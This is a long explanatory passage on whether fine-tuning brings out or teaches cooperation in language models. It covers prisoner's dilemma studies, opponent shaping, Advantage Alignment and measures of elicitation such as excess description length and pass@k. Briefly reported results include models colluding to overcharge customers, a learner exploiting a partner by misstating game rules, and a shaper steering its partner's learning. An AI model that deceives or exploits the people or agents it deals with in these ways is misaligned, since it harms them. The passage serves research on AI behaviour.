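Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used demonstrations instead of rewards. They generated 400 synthetic examples of selfish choices and 400 of moral choices, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each set. Every example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example gave a new set of payoffs, a step-by-step calculation and the best strategy, with an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection.

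The best strategy maximizes

u = (1 − κ) × (expected points, given one's beliefs about the partner) + κ × (expected points if the partner used one's own strategy).

The selfish player has κ = 0, while the moral player has κ = 1/2, which gives equal weight to self-interest and to Kant's idea of acting on rules that everyone could follow. In both sets, the player expects its partner to cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment.

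In 50 simulated test sessions with no real partner, each model stated what it would do and what it expected another participant to do in three games with six sets of payoffs each.

| Player | Opens with cooperation | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, selfish examples | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, moral examples | 98 | 89 | 6 |

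*Percentages in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, averaged over six sets of payoffs, from Lu and colleagues.*

GPT-4o already reciprocated before any of this training, cooperating 98% of the time after the other player cooperated and only 2% of the time after the other player defected. After training on selfish examples, it never returned cooperation. Training on moral examples left the averages almost unchanged, so its effect is visible only under particular sets of payoffs.

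Call the payoffs T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation and S for a lone cooperator. For a moral player that opens with cooperation, the formula favors returning cooperation when

2R − (T + S) ≥ b(T − R),

where b is the believed chance that the partner opens with cooperation. The left side is what a pair gains if both players follow the cooperative rule, and the right side is the selfish gain from defecting. With T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, the left side is −10, so the player should defect. The moral model returned cooperation in 32% of these cases, down from 90% before training, so it had learned something about the payoffs. Raising R to 55 makes the left side 10. The right side is about 12 with the belief used in training and 31.5 with the 90% chance that the model itself stated, so defection is still the right answer. The moral model nevertheless returned cooperation every time,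 as the untrained model had. Part of its cooperation therefore looks like GPT-4o's old habit rather than the new calculation.

The selfish model always opened with cooperation, even when its stated beliefs made that a mistake. With the first set of payoffs, a player with those beliefs should expect about 50 points from defecting and 27.5 from cooperating. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training examples caused this. To distinguish selfish players from other types, they had included many cases in which a selfish player should open with cooperation. The model apparently learned the common answer instead of the reason for it, as the reasoning-trace adapter may also have done.

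Selfishness carried over only partly to a trust game that was not in the training data. A selfish player should keep everything an investor sends, but the selfish model returned a share 55% of the time, compared with 95% for untrained GPT-4o. None of these games shows whether the models forgive, because each ends after one exchange. Lu and colleagues did try a repeated game, in which two sellers set prices and cooperation means overcharging customers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, untrained GPT-4o set nearly monopoly prices, and the moral model set the lowest prices of the three models.

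### Training each player on its own points

In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, each player learns to increase its own points and treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The training also counted points from later rounds, discounted by 10% a round, so the models could have learned that defecting loses them points later if the other player retaliates. But every model's score started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. The models also ended up playing greedily in the two games about dividing items.

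Garcia Segura and colleagues got the same result with Gemma-2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues used. They trained very small (rank-2) adapters for 200 to 300 rounds of updates on 20-round games. Two ordinary learners ended with exactly 1 point each per round. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updates its weights only after its partner has updated several times. This lets it learn to steer the partner's learning. The shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10, so the partner was almost always cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected.

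When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, both players cooperated and the partner got 2.86 points. The partner had the same payoffs and training method in all three experiments, but it became a defector, a victim or a cooperator depending on the player it trained with. They tested each pair together for 100 games, so the results don't show how either player would act with one it hadn't trained with.

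Ordinary training can produce cooperation instead of defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (not language models) from scratch on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, with no information about which kind of partner it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they defected when the researchers removed the programs or identified each learner's partner.

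Weis and colleagues' explanation is that a player that doesn't know its partner has to work out the partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. The partner can exploit this by pressing the player to cooperate more, and when two learners press each other, both become more cooperative. Piche and colleagues included earlier versions of the model as partners in one experiment with ordinary training, but the model still ended up defecting, perhaps because those partners weren't varied enough.

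### A term that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues obtained cooperation with a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. A player's advantage in a round is the difference between the discounted points it earned from that round onward and the average in comparable games. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment gives the move in round t this credit instead:

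Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

A is the player's advantage and B is the partner's. The discount γ (0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma) gives recent rounds more weight, and β (0.5 here) sets the strength of the added term. When β = 0, the method is the same as ordinary training.

The derivation assumes that the partner favors moves that lead to more points for itself, so the player can encourage a move by making sure the partner does well afterward. If the partner does something in round 3 that benefits the player, the player should favor moves that raise the partner's points from round 4 on, or lower them if the partner's move was harmful. Each of the player's moves therefore gets credit for its effect on the partner, multiplied by how well the player had been doing until then.

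For example, suppose the player's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, so the sum in brackets is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The player now cooperates, which gives it an advantage of −1 and its partner +3. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.71, or about 2.3, so the total credit is +1.3 and cooperating becomes more likely. Under ordinary training the credit would have been −1. If the player's advantage had instead been −1 in each of the last two rounds, the added term would be −2.3 and the total −3.3, making cooperation much less likely. Defecting in that situation makes the partner's advantage negative, and multiplying it by the negative sum adds to the credit for retaliating.

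Reciprocity is therefore built into the training objective, although the formula doesn't explicitly include tit-for-tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) also attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperative strategies.

### How the reciprocating models treated other players

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using a rank-32 adapter and eight random seeds, and tested each seed in 256 games with each partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model cooperated with copies of itself and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, it lost the first round and then defected. When they removed the term that Advantage Alignment adds, the average payoff between copies fell from 2.96 points a round to 1.0.

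Results against these three partners can't show whether the trained model forgives, just as they couldn't for the model prompted to play tit-for-tat. The evidence of forgiveness comes from sample games. In one, the partner defects, and the trained model defects in reply, then cooperates again once the partner does. Piche and colleagues print similar examples from the other two games, but they don't report how often this happens.

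The game about dividing coins, in which players exchange messages first, allows a comparison of three kinds of training with the same model.

| Training | Points with its own kind | Points with a defector | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

*Average points per round from Piche and colleagues. The defector is a model trained on its own points.*

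The model trained on joint points did best in self-play and worst against a defector, as expected of an unconditional cooperator. A researcher who looked only at self-play would have chosen it over the reciprocating model, which earned somewhat fewer joint points but lost little to a defector. The reciprocating model also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to their 37.1, so "cooperates with cooperators" is only roughly true outside the prisoner's dilemma.

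Piche and colleagues then froze the reciprocating model and trained a new learner against it, using the learner's own points as the reward. The learner learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, which lacked the frozen model's training, the same kind of learner found ways to exploit its partner, such as misstating which hand wins at rock, paper, scissors.

### Does easy training reveal a hidden disposition?

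If a short training run makes a model cooperate, that doesn't show the model was cooperative all along. A short run can also make a model selfish, so the same reasoning would imply that it had been selfish all along.

| Model | Training for each version | Selfish version | Cooperative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it (Tennant and colleagues) | 1,000 episodes | Defects nearly always | Cooperates nearly always (utilitarian reward) |
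| GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | 400 examples | Never returns cooperation | Returns cooperation 89% of the time |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Piche and colleagues) | About 6 hours on one GPU | 1.0 points a round with its copies | 2.96 points a round with its copies |

The two versions of each model can't both show what that model was already disposed to do. A short training run is evidence of a hidden disposition only if the run would probably have failed without one. Duque and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would have failed. They used Advantage Alignment to train small networks, which learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat without being trained on text about cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for a learner to acquire reciprocity from scratch, though this doesn't show how much training a language model without the ability would need.

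Training models to defect was in some respects easier than training them to cooperate. Ordinary training led to defection in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried. Advantage Alignment needed a suitable β and access to the partner's advantages during training, and in two of the three games it left two of the eight seeds playing greedily. When they applied it to Olmo 3 7B without adjusting the settings, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. This doesn't show that language models are selfish underneath either, because small networks without any pretraining also learn to defect under ordinary training.

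It is plausible that both strategies were already in the model and that training only selects between them, as a defender of latent cooperation could argue. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about both cooperation and betrayal, and before fine-tuning, Qwen could follow tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when its prompt spelled out the rule. The reversal of Gemma's selfish training is also easier to explain as a change in which strategy the model uses than as the loss and recovery of an ability.

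But selection requires very little to be in the model already. A player that sees only the previous round can face four situations, with two possible moves in each, so it could follow any of 16 fixed rules. Reinforcement learning can build any of these rules in a model that can distinguish the four situations and sometimes tries both moves. Untrained Gemma readily tries both. Garcia Segura and colleagues found labels for the moves that made it cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. If "latent" means only that a model meets these two conditions, then the reverse of tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the other player defects, is latent too. None of these studies trained a model on such an unnatural rule, so we don't know whether reciprocity is any easier to bring out.

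The reply therefore supports a latent ability to act on the partner's last move, but not a hidden preference for cooperating. GPT-4o already distinguished cooperators from defectors before Lu and colleagues trained it on any examples, which is better evidence that it could reciprocate than anything it did after training.

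## What does it mean to have a cooperative ability that does not show?

A model may defect because it misunderstood the rules, lost track of its partner's moves, or failed to carry out a reciprocal strategy. It may also be able to reciprocate but defect anyway. Fine-tuning can raise the cooperation rate in all four cases, but only in the last case did the model have the full ability before fine-tuning.

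| Why the model defects | How to check |
|---|---|
| It misunderstands the rules | Ask what each pair of moves pays |
| It loses track of the history | Ask what the partner did in a given round |
| It can't carry out a reciprocal strategy | Make following the strategy its objective and see whether it does |
| It can reciprocate but chooses otherwise | Change the goal or the partner and see whether its play changes to suit |

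### Testing comprehension apart from choice

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested whether Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 understood the rules and history of a game before studying how they played it. The paper was published in 2025, and all three models are now several generations old. The models played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a partner that moved at random, and in every round the researchers asked them questions about the prompt. Some questions covered the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player could get in one round, and others covered the history, such as what a player did in round 5 or how often it had cooperated. The models answered most types of question with 80% to 100% accuracy.

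The high scores partly reflect a well-designed prompt, which Fontana and colleagues revised until Llama 2 did well. An earlier version left out the players' running totals, and Llama 2 did much worse on questions about them because it had to calculate them itself. With the totals in the prompt, its answers were nearly perfect. The questions therefore test whether a model can find a fact in its prompt, but a player needs to do more than that to use the history well.

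The researchers also tested how the models used the game's history by pairing them with a partner that always defects. Llama 2 switched to steady defection within about five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds, but when it could see the whole record, it started cooperating again and was cooperating fully after round 50. Llama 2 had probably stopped making good use of the long record, though someone who saw only the later rounds might mistake this for forgiveness. Losing track of the history can therefore raise cooperation as well as lower it. The other two models played the same way regardless of how much history they could see, and the researchers used a ten-round history for the main experiment.

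In that experiment, each partner cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every partner that ever defected, and nearly always with one that never did. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply once the partner's rate reached 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with partners that mostly defected, and didn't always cooperate even with a partner that always did. No model showed all three traits of tit-for-tat (not defecting first, retaliating and forgiving) with any partner.

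Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative and rarely forgiving, and its play most resembled grim trigger. But it's hard to count this as a failure, because the prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and nothing they did could affect a random partner's later moves. With the standard payoffs, defecting against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time scores 4.6 points a round on average, while cooperating scores 2.7. The least forgiving model probably also scored highest. We can't tell from these games whether Llama 3 would forgive a partner when forgiving would raise its score.

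### Knowing the partner's move and acting on it

A model can understand the rules and the history and still fail to act on them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against programs that never changed their move. When asked, Mixtral predicted the program's next move correctly 96.7% of the time. A player that acted on those predictions would have fallen 0.05 points a round short of perfect play. Mixtral fell 0.54 points short, compared with 1 point for random play.

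They found a similar gap in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to interpret. Defecting is always the best reply to a partner that never changes its move, so their measure counts every cooperative move as a mistake and would make a model that preferred to cooperate look incompetent. In rock, paper, scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a wish for mutual benefit can't explain Mixtral's poor play. Llama-3-70B still fell 0.24 points short in that game when the prompt gave it the partner's actual next move. But a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fell only 0.07 points short without that help, so this weakness isn't common to all language models.

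Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap inside three newer models. The models played repeated two-move games with random payoffs against partners that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate the partner's strategy from a model's internal state just before the model moved. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Part of the shortfall came from favoring one action letter, which is neither a strategy nor a preference about cooperation.

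The probe's success mainly shows that information about the partner's strategy was available when the model chose. It doesn't mean the model had inferred much about its partner, because a simple predictor that used only the raw record estimated the strategy almost as well. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first.

These experiments test best replies to partners that don't react, so they don't test reciprocity. Piche and colleagues' tit-for-tat prompt comes closer to testing it. In the game about dividing coins, the prompt gave Qwen-2.5-7B the objective of following tit-for-tat exactly. That left little reason for the model to play any other way, so its weaker cooperation there probably reflects a missing skill.

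### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. One of its examples is a pretrained model that can't answer a test in the required format but gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Similarly, a pretrained model that can't reliably name a move might still give cooperation a higher probability after its partner cooperates than after it defects.

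The distinction between competence and performance is too permissive on its own, because it lets someone blame any failure on performance. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to say when a model really has the competence. They begin with the view they think most researchers hold, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt.

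One objection is that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. Likewise, prompting a model to cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma would produce perfect cooperation without any reciprocity.

Harding and Sharadin therefore hold that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

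### What could trying mean for a language model?

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do something when aiming at that result is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that the model has intentions. They suggest testing this by changing the prompt. If a model is trying to add, its answer to "what is 23 + 34" should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". To measure the ability, a researcher discards the answers that fail this test and counts the successes among the rest.

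A model that is trying to reciprocate should respond to a change in its partner's last move but not to new labels for the moves or a different order of options. It is less clear whether a change of language should matter. Huynh and colleagues found that, under identical rules and payoffs, prompts in Arabic produced the most constant defection, while prompts in English and Chinese favored win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a move that paid well and otherwise switches. Harding and Sharadin would ignore translations if the model will only be used in one language. The finding therefore counts against a general ability to reciprocate, but not against an ability to reciprocate in English.

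The tester must also choose which ability to test for. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), language models in earlier research often played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally, but their cooperation rates barely responded to the chance of another round or to the reward for cooperating. A model that plays tit-for-tat this way is copying its partner and may not be using cooperation to increase its reward.

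The account works better for addition than for simple reciprocity. A model can try to add and get the wrong sum. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a model whose choices depend on its partner's last move in the right way has already reciprocated. Trying to reciprocate is almost the same as succeeding, so on this account nearly every model that can read the record would have the ability, even one that always defects. The difference between trying and succeeding matters more in the game with hats, books and balls, where a model can try to reciprocate but misjudge whether its partner's last proposal was cooperative.

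Harding and Sharadin discuss a related problem, using an imagined model whose training ensures that it never tries to write hate speech. We might want to say that the training removed the ability, although the model might still succeed if it tried. One solution they consider is to ask whether the action is practically available, based on the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. By this measure, forgiveness is barely available to a model that has a 1% probability of resuming cooperation after its partner does, but readily available if the probability is 40%.

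### Why fine-tuning might make a model try

Harding and Sharadin use their account to explain how training on human preferences affects a model. This training involves few updates compared with pretraining, usually penalizes large departures from the original model, and is easy to undo. They conclude that, for most abilities, it changes how often the model tries but not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. If that is right, a short fine-tuning run could also make a model try again.

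A fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different model from the original, so its success at cooperating in repeated games is only indirect evidence that the original had the ability. The evidence is stronger when fine-tuning needs less computing power compared with the original training.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, proposed a more generous criterion. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can get the model to perform it. The method must bring out a latent ability rather than add a new one, but whether fine-tuning does this is what we are trying to find out. The limit on data doesn't help much either, because every fine-tuning run on games described so far used far less data than pretraining, including the run whose 400 examples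 stopped GPT-4o from returning cooperation.

### Which parts of cooperation are skills?

A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take unsafe actions under pressure, finds this tendency largely unrelated to their general capability. The tendency to cooperate may be similarly unrelated to capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* finds that models play competitive games increasingly alike but still differ in cooperation across developers and generations. We would expect this if cooperation depended mostly on propensities shaped by each developer's training, although the two kinds of game may also require different skills.

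Defecting can be a good way to pursue the goal in the prompt. GPT-4, for example, scored more by refusing to forgive the partner that defected once than it would have by playing tit-for-tat. Training it to forgive that partner would have changed its priorities without teaching it a new skill. The selfish examples probably changed GPT-4o's priorities too, since they are unlikely to have destroyed its ability to recognize a cooperative move.

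Forgiving at the right rate is closer to a skill, because a player can forgive too little or too much. The table compares players that copy their partner's last move but forgive different shares of defections. The cooperation rates assume a 5% error rate. The last column assumes no errors and shows how many points a partner gains by defecting once and then cooperating again.

| Defections forgiven | Cooperation between copies | Partner's gain from one defection |
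|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −1 |
| 10% | 74% | −0.7 |
| One third | 87.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 91% | +0.5 |
| All | 95% | +2 |

A player that forgives too little gets stuck in retaliation after errors, and one that forgives too much invites exploitation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes modeling such tendencies with a hill-shaped curve, on which success is likely only within a certain range. Finding that range takes some understanding of the game. If the lone defector's payoff falls from 5 points to 4, the highest forgiveness rate that doesn't reward a deliberate defection rises from one third to two thirds.

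A good player would also try to tell errors from deliberate defections. A partner who means to cooperate but errs in 5% of rounds will defect three or more times in only about 1% of ten-round games, so that many defections probably aren't all accidents. Models may find such inferences difficult. When Sobotka and colleagues described two possible strategies and asked which one the partner was using, probes of the larger models' internal states identified the strategy correctly more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each strategy also depended on whether a round was "blue" or "red".

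A training run that makes a model forgive every defection may have changed only its propensity to forgive. If the trained model instead forgives about a third of defections and adjusts that rate when the payoffs change, it is using a skill that training either brought out or taught.

Researchers can also test whether a model can design a forgiving strategy without asking it to play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote complete strategies in ordinary language, which were then converted into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, some with a 10% chance that each move would be flipped. In the matches with flipped moves, a strategy had to cope with errors, but the model that wrote it didn't have to keep track of the game.

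### Is there a line between latent and absent?

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal states while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This test is easy to apply, but the result depends on how hard people have searched for a prompt. GPT-4's forgiveness would have seemed absent until someone told the model that the other player could make mistakes. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma doesn't fit either category well, because the model sometimes cooperated without training but did so far more often with the adapter.

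The opposing view is that ability is a matter of degree. Harding and Sharadin accept that fine-tuning differs from training only in degree, and suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the computing power that fine-tuning needs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success with two thresholds, a lower one below which success is practically impossible and an upper one above which it is reliable. If training raises a model's chance of returning to cooperation from 5% to 95%, there may be no point at which it suddenly gains the ability. A better question is how much the training added, which some researchers try to measure in bits.

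This view suits reciprocity in two-move games, where even a player choosing at random makes the reciprocal move half the time. But some abilities do seem to appear suddenly. The best example here is in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), where Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image-generating models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did.

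Two other methods worked consistently from about 6,000 steps. In one, the researchers adjusted the model's internal representation of color or size. In the other, they asked for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods push the model towards the right answer, but the push alone can't explain their success, because it failed on earlier versions of the models and began to work at about the same step in every run. Something in the models must have changed by then, before ordinary prompts could reveal it.

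Park and colleagues got a similar result with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, their model still did not produce pictures of women wearing hats from ordinary prompts, but adjusting its internal representations produced such pictures much earlier in training. They conclude that models acquire abilities suddenly and that ordinary prompts may elicit those abilities late or never.

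They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from artificial data with simple combinations of features. Reciprocity may not begin at such a clear point in a language model trained on text about many forms of cooperation. Their two methods also left the model's weights unchanged, so they resemble a new prompt more than fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that an ability can exist before ordinary prompts elicit it, but it doesn't show that an ability that appears only after fine-tuning existed beforehand.

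## How can the amount of teaching in a fine-tuning run be measured?

A fine-tuning run can bring out an ability the model already has (elicitation), give it one it lacked (teaching), or do some of each. Researchers estimate the amount of teaching by measuring how many weights the run needs to change, how many bits of information the model takes from the training data, or how often the model shows the desired behavior before fine-tuning. These measures work best for behavior that a model could hardly produce without the relevant skill, such as solving a hard mathematics problem. Reciprocity in a two-move game is much easier to produce by chance or to learn from a few examples, so the fact that a model needed little training is only weak evidence that it could already reciprocate.

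### How few weights are enough?

If a model already has an ability, training very few of its weights may be enough to bring it out. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained small numbers of randomly chosen weights and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one with every weight fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 20% on a test and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, these results would correspond to scores of up to 50% and about 77%.

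The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families. The numbers are upper limits on how many weights a task needs, because selecting the weights more carefully than at random might give the same result with fewer.

The adapter that restored Mistral-7B's cooperation has about 42 million weights, more than 400 times as many as these experiments needed to recover 95% of the gap. But Liu and colleagues report only one size of adapter, and a much smaller one might have worked as well. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, the thinnest possible, recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning while training about 0.03% as many weights. For Mistral-7B, a rank-1 adapter on the same tables would have 2.6 million weights, a sixteenth of what Liu and colleagues used. The size of their adapter is therefore not evidence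 that the run involved a lot of teaching.

A tiny adapter wouldn't prove elicitation either. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 42 million weights could hold 84 million bits, and ten weights could hold 20. The estimate comes from models that learned facts, so it is only a rough guide to adapters. But tit-for-tat takes about five bits to specify, by a count given below, so even ten weights could probably store it.

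### Measuring information in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a model learns from its training data, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the model's loss on each label, the correct answer to a training example. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, but now in base 2, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 10% gives 3.32 bits and 90% gives 0.15 bits.

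EDL is the total loss on the training labels, each measured just before the model learns from it, minus the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i when it first appears in training, n is the number of labels, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum includes only the first pass over the data, even if training makes several.

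Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has trained hers and wants Bob to have the result. Bob has the training questions but not the answers. Alice sends him the answers one at a time instead of sending billions of weights, and both train a copy of the original model on each answer in the same way, so their copies stay identical. The less the current model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. The sum of the losses is the total length of Alice's message. Sending n new answers using the finished model would still take n × L bits, so only the difference between the message length and n × L is information the model has absorbed and can use on new examples.

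Two invented runs show the calculation. In the first, the model gives the right move a probability of 10%, then 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%. Its losses are 3.32, 1.00, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.15 bits, or 4.94 in total. The finished model loses 0.15 bits on a new example, so

EDL = 4.94 − 5 × 0.15 = 4.19 bits.

In the second run, the model guesses at 50% for 150 labels, then catches on and gives the right move a probability of 90% for the last 50:

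EDL = 150 × 1 + 50 × 0.15 − 200 × 0.15 = 127.5 bits.

Both models perform equally well after training, but the second learned about 30 times as much information from its data. The first label in the first run carried more than 3 bits, even though there are only two moves, because the model had assigned the correct move a probability below 1/8.

The average number of bits per label would be misleading here because it is higher in the quick run (0.84) than in the slow one (0.64). Repeating the same training with more or less data shows the difference between the runs.

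| Labels in the training set | Quick run, total | Quick run, per label | Slow run, total | Slow run, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.19 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 4.19 | 0.03 | 127.5 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 4.19 | 0.02 | 127.5 | 0.64 |

*EDL in bits for the two invented runs, with one pass through the data. The slow learner's loss drops from 1 bit to 0.15 right after the 150th label.*

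In the quick run, the average falls from the start because further labels add nothing. In the slow run, it stays at zero until the model learns the task, then jumps before declining. Donoway and colleagues classify a run as elicitation if the curve falls throughout and as teaching if it first rises.

### What bit counts have shown so far

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information. Unlocking and teaching also produced different EDL curves.

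The best evidence for this interpretation comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100 and turned a teaching task into an elicitation task. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero. A model can memorize random labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, so EDL isn't simply a measure of how much training took place.

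However, the number of bits depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, a model improves more slowly, so its early losses add up to more bits even if its final loss is the same. A count of 50 bits therefore means little on its own and should be compared with counts from runs that use the same method. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to the reward-trained models of Tennant and colleagues or Piche and colleagues.

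EDL also predicts when an adapter is too small for its task. Donoway and colleagues find that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, but only above 1 bit per weight for teaching. The Mistral-7B adapter has 42 million weights, so its limit for teaching is 42 million bits, which the run could not have reached. The training traces contain fewer than 900,000 words, or roughly 1.2 million tokens. Even if the model had guessed every token at random from its 32,000-token vocabulary, at 15 bits a token, the total would be only 18 million bits. The adapter was more than large enough, whether the run taught cooperation or elicited it.

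### How often does the untrained model already succeed?

The third measure requires no fine-tuning. A researcher samples the original model many times and counts how often it produces the behavior. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar test for whether an action is practically available to a model.

The usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a pass@1 of 2% on a problem has a pass@256 of 99.4%. If training then raises its pass@1 to 80%, the model arguably could already solve the problem and now just does so more often.

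*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long debate by making this argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained models solved more problems when both had enough attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On a set of competition problems, the untrained model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones.

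Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the untrained model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. They concede that if k were astronomically large, even random text would eventually contain a solution.

Their result on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, matters more for cooperation. A distilled model still scored well above its untrained version even with many attempts, so distillation apparently did add something. The adapter for Mistral-7B was closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning because six other models wrote its training traces, so the argument that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities doesn't apply to it.

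### Replies to the sampling argument

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller models, but *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clear counterexample. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. If the untrained model had 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed all 12,800 times, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. A rise from there to 100% is hard to describe as merely doing something more often.

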